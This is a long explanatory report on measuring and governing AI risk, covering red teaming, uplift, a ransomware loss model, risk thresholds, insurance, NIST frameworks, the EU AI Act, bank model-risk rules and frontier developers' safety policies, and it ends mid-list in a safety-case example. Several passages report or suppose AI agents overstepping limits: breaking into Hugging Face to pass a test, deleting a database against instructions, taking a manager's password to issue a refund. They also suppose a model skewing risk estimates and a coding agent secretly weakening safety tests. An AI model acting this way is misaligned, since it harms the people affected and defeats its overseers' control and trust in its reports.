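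If a penetration tester finds an unlocked administrator account, the owner can lock it, and the tester can confirm that the route is closed. A chatbot, by contrast, usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack prompt may succeed once and fail the next 19 times. The red team therefore reports a success rate, and after retraining, the team has to test other wordings of the request as well as the original.

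A clean penetration test is weak evidence of security, but the testers can at least check every machine in scope against a catalogue of known flaws. Nobody has a comparable list of the prompts that make a particular model misbehave. A clean red-team result therefore shows mainly that these testers found nothing in the time they had. Better testers might have found a great deal. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker outperformed human testers at prompt injection.

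A red team's success rate also does not show how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because the testers choose the hardest prompts they can think of. Red teaming is best suited to reasoning about the worst case, since each success proves that the worst case is at least that bad.

To find out how much harm a success would cause, researchers can measure uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone. They might ask 200 novices to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, half with the model and half with only a search engine. If 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. In November 2026, NIST released draft guidance on such work, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until 22 February. SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI. Jackson and colleagues expect studies with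 recruited participants to become more important, because criminals are adopting AI and it will soon be hard to observe what they could do without it.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

Uplift still has to be converted into an estimate of harm. SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a method for this that resembles the reactor study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps. The modeller chooses scenarios, breaks each into measurable parts, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators of AI ability such as test scores, has experts judge how that ability changes each part, and combines the results.

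Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber-attack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. The estimates without AI were:

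| Part of the model | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The number of groups shows how such estimates come about. The researchers assumed that there were 200 ten-person groups with the right level of skill. They took 40% to be attacking companies of this size, 40% of those to be both copying and encrypting data, and 29% of the remainder to be breaking in through a software flaw:

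200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

They rounded this to ten. They estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways: 150 based on a group's working hours, 350 based on reports of past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working hours.

The chance of success came from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The attack has to get through a series of steps, and the researchers estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the previous one had worked. They gave attackers a 90% chance of collecting the data, for example, and an 80% chance of encrypting the systems. Multiplying all the steps together gave 6.4%. A successful attack cost $815,000, or about $0.8 million, including an average ransom that allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay. The expected loss was therefore

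10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers extended their ransom figures to all the attackers they thought were active and got about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the $102 million, and the check does not cover recovery costs.

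### Asking experts what AI changes

No records could show how much AI changes these numbers, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the change, using a version of the Delphi method. Experts first estimate separately, then discuss one another's reasons and estimate again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that such procedures are standard in high-stakes fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025).

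The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They asked each specialist, in effect, how the attack would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a particular hacking problem. The questions covered ten parts of the model at five levels of difficulty, which required 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The specialists sometimes struggled. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently overlooking the starting point, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

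Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since an AI model is helping to judge the danger of AI models. A model that recognized the purpose of the exercise might also have an incentive to skew its answers.

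A computer then drew values from the estimated ranges 100,000 times and multiplied them. For the ransomware scenario with the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave a yearly loss of between $9 million and $1.7 billion in 90% of the draws. The most common value was about $103 million. This is the peak of a lopsided distribution, while the earlier $102 million is a product of best guesses, so the difference between them doesn't show how much risk AI added. When the researchers compared averages calculated in the same way, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

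Chains of this kind can underestimate risk if they treat the steps as independent, which matters particularly for AI. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds about 6% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single skill decides all four. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so improvements are likely to affect several steps together. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by tying their estimates to test scores, but Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence.

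A chain also leaves out steps that nobody has thought of. For example, a risk model of OpenAI's tests would have needed to include the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Criminal cyber-attacks have a long history and a shared catalogue of steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for AI systems that escape control, and suggest treating many current totals as lower bounds. The method is therefore more useful for the part of AI risk that most resembles ordinary computer security.

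### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An estimate helps with a decision only if someone has said how much risk is too much, which a risk threshold does directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, such thresholds typically combine a probability with an amount of harm (*FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a threshold under which an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

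A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks, which use capability as a proxy for risk.

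Two models can cross the same capability threshold but pose different levels of risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one lets only vetted hospitals use its model while the other publishes the weights. The published model could do far more harm because anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying expected harm by a number for each form of release. The number is 1 for access through a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for published weights.

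Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to prevent. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. This seems sensible for now, but the uncertainty remains, because someone must still judge how much harm a given ability would lead to when setting capability thresholds.

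Existing thresholds often omit a number for either likelihood or severity. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without specifying how much harm is severe. New laws in California and New York describe a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, but don't set a maximum probability. Anterola and colleagues tried to work out a numerical threshold for biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence.

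Older industries have set numerical targets. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. British nuclear regulation uses figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant per year for serious accidents. Testing a chatbot 3,000 times without a failure supports an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 uses. The units differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a chatbot used a million times a day would need a failure rate of one in a billion uses to fail only about once in three years.

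Aircraft makers couldn't prove their figure by test flights either, since they would need about three billion hours without a failure. Instead, they test parts and combine the results. If each of two independent hydraulic systems has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. AI developers can't multiply small probabilities in this way until they can show that their safeguards fail independently. For example, a developer may use a second model to check the first, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and two copies of one model very often will.

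### Guesses with false precision

Critics can fairly call these estimates guesses that look like measurements. The ransomware calculation gives $102 million, but using all the low figures in the table gives about $1.7 million and using all the high ones $2.4 billion, even with the chance of success fixed at 6.4%. The figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but the range is too wide to justify stating the estimate to three digits. The baseline for cybercrime as a whole is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

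Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve its estimates. Jackson and colleagues report that many workshop participants doubted the value of more complicated models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. A flood model can be checked against past floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

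They reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. A developer who releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a probability. Murray and colleagues argue that a statement such as "AI will significantly increase attacks" is hard to prove wrong, while a prediction of a tenfold rise in losses can be checked a year later. People can also use numbers to find where they disagree. Someone who thinks the $102 million figure is absurd can say whether the problem is the ten groups, the 200 attempts or the cost of recovery.

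The reply gives a good reason to publish estimates, but not to let them decide everything. Suppose a security measure would halve the number of successful ransomware attacks, saving about $0.8 million a year on the lowest figures and $1.2 billion on the highest. If it costs $500,000, it is worth buying in either case. If it costs $100 million, the range is too wide to show whether it is worth buying. If a regulator has limited expected losses to $500 million, the range is also too wide to show whether the limit is met. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that models with different estimates of total damage may still identify the same measures as most helpful.

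### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money when they underestimate risks, so their willingness to cover an AI risk is some evidence that it can be priced. Many have been cautious. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking permission from US regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

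An exclusion doesn't prove that a risk is large or impossible to price. Insurers also removed data breaches from many general policies in the 2010s, while a separate market for cyber insurance grew. A separate market has begun to form for AI too. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover claims against a company whose AI tool performs worse than expected. A policy might pay out, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and a customer sued over the result. The insurer can test the chatbot beforehand, and the policy caps the payout.

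Failures that affect many customers at once are much harder to insure. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI system. The group's annual loss expectancy is $100 million. If the failures are independent, there will usually be between 80 and 120 claims a year, and an insurer that charges a little over $10,000 per company should make a profit over time. If all the companies rely on the same model and fail together, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in claims in the other. The average is the same, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers have good reason to worry about the second case because a few developers supply the models behind many products.

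When insurers can't measure how likely a failure is, they can still assess how carefully a customer manages the risk. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) expected that insurers and courts might want companies to show reasonable use of NIST's AI risk guidance as part of due care. They aimed to give companies practices that an outsider could check even when nobody could yet measure the probability of harm. For example, an insurer can verify that a clinic keeps logs, limits what its AI assistant can access and has someone who can switch it off at night, even if the insurer can't say exactly how much each precaution reduces the expected loss.

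## Standards and laws for organisations that build or use AI

NIST was still drafting its guidance on AI risk when Barrett and colleagues suggested that insurers and courts might rely on it. The finished version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any industry. It sets no limit on acceptable risk, so each organisation has to choose its own.

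### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The core of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, grouped under four functions. Govern has 19 outcomes, on policies, training and responsibility. Map has 18, on what a system is for and whom it could affect. Measure has 22, on testing and monitoring, and Manage has 13, on deciding what to do about the risks. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern, continue with Map, and then repeat the whole process for as long as they use the system.

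Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions on its website. The agent can read a customer's account, block a lost card and refund fees of up to $50. It runs on a model from an outside developer and will handle 200,000 conversations a month.

Under Govern, the bank adds the agent to its inventory of AI systems, makes senior executives responsible for the decision to use it, and plans for a failure at the developer. Under Map, it writes down the agent's purpose, the limits of its knowledge, and the likelihood and size of each effect on customers. It also sets its risk tolerance, which might be that the agent seriously misleads at most 50 customers a month about fees, or one conversation in 4,000.

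Under Measure, the bank tests the agent in conditions similar to real use and records how far the results apply to other conditions. Since n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, the bank would need about 12,000 independent test conversations without a serious error to show that the agent meets the bank's tolerance. The bank also checks whether the agent treats some groups of customers worse than others, and gives customers a way to report problems and appeal.

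Under Manage, the bank decides whether to go ahead. NIST advises considering alternatives that don't use AI, which here might be a better help page. If the bank launches the agent, it gives someone the authority and the means to switch it off, and keeps monitoring the developer's model for changes. Where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks.

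The bank's freedom to set its own tolerance is a weakness. If it had decided to accept 500 misled customers a month, 1,200 clean tests would have been enough for the same agent to pass. NIST acknowledges that some organisations may not yet be able to apply the framework because nobody has worked out what level of risk is tolerable for their use.

### Fourteen differences from traditional software

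NIST already had detailed guidance on cybersecurity and privacy when it began planning its AI Risk Management Framework. Stanford HAI, a research institute, asked at the time whether AI posed fundamentally different risks from the digital systems already running in places such as power plants. NIST answered in Appendix B of the framework, which lists 14 risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software.

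Three of them concern data. The training data may not represent the setting where people use the system, and there may be no correct answer to compare its output with. AI also depends on very large and complex datasets, which can go out of date or lose their connection with the purpose they were collected for. The network that classified skin lesions partly by doctors' ink markings had this kind of problem.

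Four of the risks concern the model. A model may contain billions or trillions of decision points. Reusing a model that someone else has trained can improve performance, but it adds statistical uncertainty and makes bias harder to manage. The failures of large models are harder to predict, and changes during training, intentional or not, can fundamentally alter what a system does. Emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered two years later, is an example of this last risk.

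Five more risks concern testing and upkeep. AI systems may need more frequent maintenance because the world changes after they are trained. How they work is hard to understand, and their results can be hard to reproduce. Standards for testing them are underdeveloped, it is difficult to decide what to test, and developers can predict or detect side effects only statistically. The remaining two risks are the loss of privacy when AI combines data about people and the environmental impact of the computing.

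Only one of the 14 risks, changes during training, explicitly allows for an attacker, since an intentional change could be sabotage. An attacker could exploit several of the others, but all of them can cause harm without one. NIST then lists five gaps in the guidance that existed before 2023. Two concern attacks on models and other security abuses involving AI. The other three concern harmful bias, generative AI, and the use of outside technology or of models retrained for new purposes. So NIST thought that security guidance needed extending, in addition to the work on failures that nobody causes deliberately.

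Appendix B of NIST's framework is better evidence that AI can fail without an attacker than that AI's risks are unique. Elsewhere, NIST includes privacy and energy use among the risks that AI shares with other software. Other software also goes out of date. A hand-coded tax program gives wrong answers once tax rates change, although a programmer can find the old rate in the code and replace it. The appendix's points about testing describe a larger difference, because the tax program's developers can at least look up the right answers.

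The list also predates the widespread use of agents. It has no entry as specific as an agent breaking into another company's computers to pass a test. The closest entries cover unpredictable failures and undetected side effects.

### The draft successor of December 2026

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and asked for public comment. "SI" replaces "AI" in the title. The framework's emblem still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so organisations that have arranged their work under those headings should be able to keep them. The change from 1.0 to 2.0 is significant because NIST had reserved a new first number for major revisions.

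Some of the pressure for change was political. According to a notice with the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Among the 72 outcomes of 2023, this mainly affects those on diversity. One category under Govern covers workforce diversity, and an outcome under Map calls for demographic diversity among the people who describe a system's setting. None of the outcomes mentions misinformation or climate change, though one covers the environmental impact of training models.

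The outcome on fairness and bias is separate from these. Even if NIST removed it, a bank would still have reason to test for bias, because US law forbids discrimination in lending.

### Extending cybersecurity to AI

NIST's other approach starts from security. NIST's Cyber AI Profile adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI. The agency released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January, according to The National Law Review. SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025) lists the six functions the profile keeps from the framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI to defend computers, and attacks that criminals carry out with AI.

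For the bank, Identify would mean listing the agent's model, its data and every account it can use. Protect would mean restricting those accounts, and Detect would mean watching for signs of attack, such as one visitor asking about hundreds of customers. If an attack succeeded, the bank would respond by cutting off the agent's access and recover by restoring the service from a clean copy.

The control overlays are more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, where least privilege, for example, is listed as AC-6. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and adapts them to it. NIST proposed AI overlays for five situations, including the use of a single agent and of several agents working together, and scheduled an update on them for the same January 2026 workshop as the profile. For the bank's agent, AC-6 could mean that the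 agent can open only the records of the customer who has signed in, and that the payment system itself rejects any refund above $50.

The two approaches cover different parts of the bank's risk:

| What could happen | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Cyber AI Profile and overlays |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password for the agent's settings | One general outcome on security | Covered in detail |
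| Text in a payment reference tricks the agent into revealing an account balance | One general outcome on security | Covered, mainly by limiting access |
| The agent tells customers that an overdraft is free when it isn't | Covered by testing and monitoring | Mostly missed |
| The agent refunds fees less often to customers who write poor English | Covered by testing for bias | Missed |
| The developer updates the model and its answers get worse | Covered by monitoring outside models | Covered only if the update is a security problem |
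| The agent finds a manager's password and issues a $400 refund | Partly covered by monitoring and the power to switch it off | Partly covered by access limits and logs |

The wrong answer about overdrafts falls outside security for the same reason the wrong drug dose in the hospital does. A security team could implement every control in the overlay without testing the agent's answers about fees.

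A bank that used only the 2023 framework would have the opposite problem, because only one of the 72 outcomes mentions security. That outcome calls for the bank to evaluate the agent's security and resilience but lists no protective measures. NIST refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework for those, and testers can take ideas for attacks from NIST's separate taxonomy.

The $400 refund calls for both a cap in the payment system and a study of the agent's behaviour. If the cap also applied to the manager's account, the refund would fail whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. But to learn why the agent went looking for a password and whether it would do so again, the bank would have to study its behaviour, as the 2023 framework recommends for systems in use.

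Someone also has to be in charge of both AI risk management and computer security. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announced Witte's draft on company-wide technology risk, lists AI as a separate discipline beside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. But it stresses that cybersecurity governance should be central to all risk management. A bank that took this literally might put its head of security in charge of the agent, though that person would not normally know whether the agent's answers about overdrafts were right.

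### International standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and consider the effects on individuals and society. Outside auditors can certify that it meets the requirements.

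ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on AI risk, but organisations can't be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from which NIST also took its definition of "risk management". A bank might use ISO/IEC 23894 to work out how to assess its AI agent, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show customers that it does so regularly. The certificate would show that the bank has a process for finding and correcting wrong answers, but not how many wrong answers the agent gives.

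### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires risk management for systems that it classes as high-risk. A customer-service agent would not usually be one of them. If the bank also let its agent judge whether customers could afford a loan, the agent would become high-risk, because the Act classes assessments of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which an EU code of practice sets out in detail.

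The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 9 requires the system's provider (the organisation that develops it or sells it under its own name) to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

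1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. add any risks that come to light after the system is on the market;
4. take measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it chose in advance. Like NIST's framework, the Act doesn't set a numerical level of acceptable risk. Ignoring NIST's framework carries no fine, but a provider that neglects these duties under the Act faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

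Article 15 sets separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. If a system keeps learning after release, robustness also includes preventing its biased output from distorting what it learns next. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how the system behaves, and the attacks listed in the Act include poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

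Suppose the bank trained its loan model on data from years of low unemployment. When unemployment rises, the model approves too many people who can't repay, which is a failure of accuracy and perhaps of robustness. If an applicant finds that adding the phrase "senior executive" to any application raises the score, and tells others, the bank has a cybersecurity problem. The Act is right to separate these faults, because the bank would need economic data to find the first and people trying to fool the model to find the second. But both may come from the same weakness, which is that the model relies on something that predicted repayment only under the conditions of its training. The bank might have to retrain the model either way, and should then repeat both kinds of test.

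### Banks' experience with models that fail unaided

Banks have used statistical models for decades to set prices, approve loans and estimate possible losses. In 2011 US regulators issued joint guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. This harm can occur without an attacker, for instance when a mortgage model fitted to years of rising house prices badly underestimates defaults as prices fall.

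The guidance told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people other than the developers challenge each one. These reviewers check whether the model's design makes sense, monitor whether conditions have changed since it was built, and compare its predictions with what happened. Much of this reappears in NIST's 2023 framework, which includes an inventory of AI systems and assessment by people who did not build them.

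The comparison with real outcomes works particularly well for models of trading losses. A bank might use a model to calculate a loss so large that it should exceed it on only 1% of trading days. In a year of 250 trading days, the expected number of such losses is

250 × 0.01 = 2.5

If there are ten such days in a year, something is almost certainly wrong with the model, because a correct one would produce ten or more in only about 0.03% of years, assuming the days are independent. International banking rules have used this kind of count since the 1990s. Regulators start asking questions at five such days and respond most strongly at ten.

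A customer-service agent is much harder to check in this way. The bank sees its trading losses every day, but a customer who is wrongly told that an overdraft is free may not complain for months, or ever. The bank therefore has to look for errors itself. If staff review 500 conversations a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, they have a 61% chance of finding none. If they review 5,000, that chance falls to under 1%, but at five minutes each the reviews would take more than 400 hours.

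In 2026 the federal regulator of national banks gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI. It is mainly for AI that generates content or acts as an agent, because the regulator's ordinary principles of model risk management still cover other AI. Cybersecurity is one of the framework's 16 components, which also include permitted use, human oversight, testing, outside suppliers and recovery from failure.

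Examiners are to judge a system by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Raising the agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000 would call for stronger controls even if the model stayed the same. The bank might then require staff to approve every large refund.

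The regulator doesn't want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks can record an AI system's wrong answer about fees as a compliance risk and its bad lending decision as a credit risk, as they would if an employee were responsible. This is sensible for banks, which already have specialists in each category. A small software company has no such specialists and might overlook a risk if nobody there were responsible for AI as a whole.

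The banking rules show that, long before chatbots, organisations knew how to manage models that can fail without an attacker. Their methods relied heavily on each model having a narrow job and a measurable result.

### Whether frameworks reduce harm

NIST published its framework without offering evidence that using it would reduce harm, and left that question to future work with others. It listed nine benefits that users could expect, including clearer processes, a better culture and more capacity for testing. Any of these might prevent accidents, but NIST did not list fewer accidents as a benefit.

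A simple comparison of organisations with and without a framework would be misleading. Careful banks are probably more likely to adopt one, and they might have had fewer accidents anyway. Adoption also changes how many incidents are recorded. Suppose a bank's AI agent misleads 100 customers a month and the bank notices 20 of these cases. After adopting a framework, the bank reduces the number of misled customers to 60 and notices 45. The harm has fallen by 40%, but the bank's records show more than twice as many incidents as before.

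A fairer test would be for a banking group to introduce the new measures in a randomly chosen half of its subsidiaries and have the same reviewers check the same number of conversations in each half. This would show whether the measures reduced common errors, but not whether they reduced catastrophes, which are too rare for such a comparison.

Without such evidence, it is hard to answer critics who see frameworks mainly as a source of paperwork. Of NIST's 72 outcomes, 37 call for documentation, including 15 of the 18 under Map. NIST says that the actions it describes "do not constitute a checklist", and warns that the framework alone will not give an organisation the right incentives. But documents are easier to produce and audit than safe behaviour, so a company under pressure to show progress may well concentrate on them.

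Some of the paperwork is useful. One outcome under Measure calls for a record of how far a system's results apply beyond the conditions it was developed in. If the skin lesion network had come with a note about the ink in its training images, a clinic with unmarked images would have had reason to test it again. Records help less if nobody has to act on them. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company resumed testing.

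Written rules can also make an organisation feel safer than it is. Replit's coding agent deleted Lemkin's database against his explicit instruction. A bank's policy can forbid its agent to refund more than $50, but the policy limits the agent only if the payment system enforces it. An examiner can check this in a few minutes by using the agent's account to request a refund of $51 in a test version of the system.

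## Risk frameworks and safety cases at frontier developers

A bank can cap the refunds its AI agent issues because it knows what the agent is for. The company that trained the underlying model has a harder time deciding whether to keep training, use or release it, because millions of people could use the model in ways the company never considered. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have been writing their own rules for these decisions since Anthropic published the first set in 2023.

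### The common design

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most of them follow the same four steps. The developer:

1. names the severe harms it wants to prevent, such as a biological attack;
2. describes the level of ability at which a model could make each harm much more likely, and the safeguards such a model would need;
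3. tests new models for that ability;
4. decides whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training or to release the model.

A developer might set a threshold at a model being able to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a new model can do this, the developer has to block requests for such help and protect the model's weights from theft, or not release the model.

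Both safeguards come from computer security and are designed to stop human attackers. One keeps criminals from misusing the product, and the other keeps them from copying the model's weights and removing the restrictions. Several developers measure their protection of weights against a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. The fourth level should stop most operations by the world's most capable state hackers. IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* also recommends defence in depth, the security principle of using several layers of protection in case one fails. It suggests looking for gaps by type of activity, stage of a model's development, and threat.

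### Three current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but the company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

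| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" in each risk area | Critical and tracked capability levels |
| Effect of reaching one | Safeguards the company plans for itself, with stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Extra safeguards, and a safety case before broad release |
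| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

The developers differ on how severe a harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure.

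Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and so address misuse. Anthropic also decides which attackers each safeguard has to stop, as security specialists do. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its standard for protecting model weights at this level has to stop. It argued that criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to find a universal jailbreak than to steal the model.

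A third threshold concerns harm that starts with the model. A model reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A developer would then need to show that the model can't commit such sabotage, that it has no tendency to, or that the company would prevent it.

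The last threshold is for models that automate AI research. AI could reach it by, for example, doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold overall gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

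The threshold is difficult to apply. Suppose other causes would have slowed progress from a ninefold gain to a threefold gain, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but progress is no faster than before. In July Anthropic decided that such a case would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

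OpenAI's framework covers some harms from models indirectly, by measuring abilities that are dangerous whether a person or a model uses them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal could use that ability, and so could an agent that breaks into another company on its own. No OpenAI model had this rating in July, so the framework's rule about safeguards during development did not yet apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

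Google DeepMind now treats misalignment and AI research as one area of risk. This makes sense because a model that does much of a company's research has more opportunities to interfere with that research. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the framework's new version an improvement overall, but calls its governance section thin and finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

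### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of the claims the developer wants others to accept, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

Safety cases developed in industries where a single accident can kill many people. Britain began licensing nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale, and operators have to justify the safety of their plants to a regulator. Under Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence requires a similar argument for military systems. Offshore oil companies have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

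A regulator can prescribe particular precautions, such as the thickness of a pipe, instead of asking for a safety case. That works well when the regulator knows which precautions are sufficient. Nobody knows this for future AI models, which makes safety cases attractive. Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each level of ability would require. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make.

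According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before the company releases a model broadly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by proposing that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities bring new complexity.

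### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model as a coding agent. Over six months the model will do 60,000 tasks on the software that tests future models for safety, and the developer wants to show that it won't secretly weaken those tests. The case might go like this:

1. In 3,000 trial tasks that gave the model an opportunity to tamper with a test, it never did.
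2. The model therefore tampers in at most about 1 task in 1,000.
3. Human reviewers found 190 of 200 flaws that colleagues had planted in similar code, so they miss about 5%.
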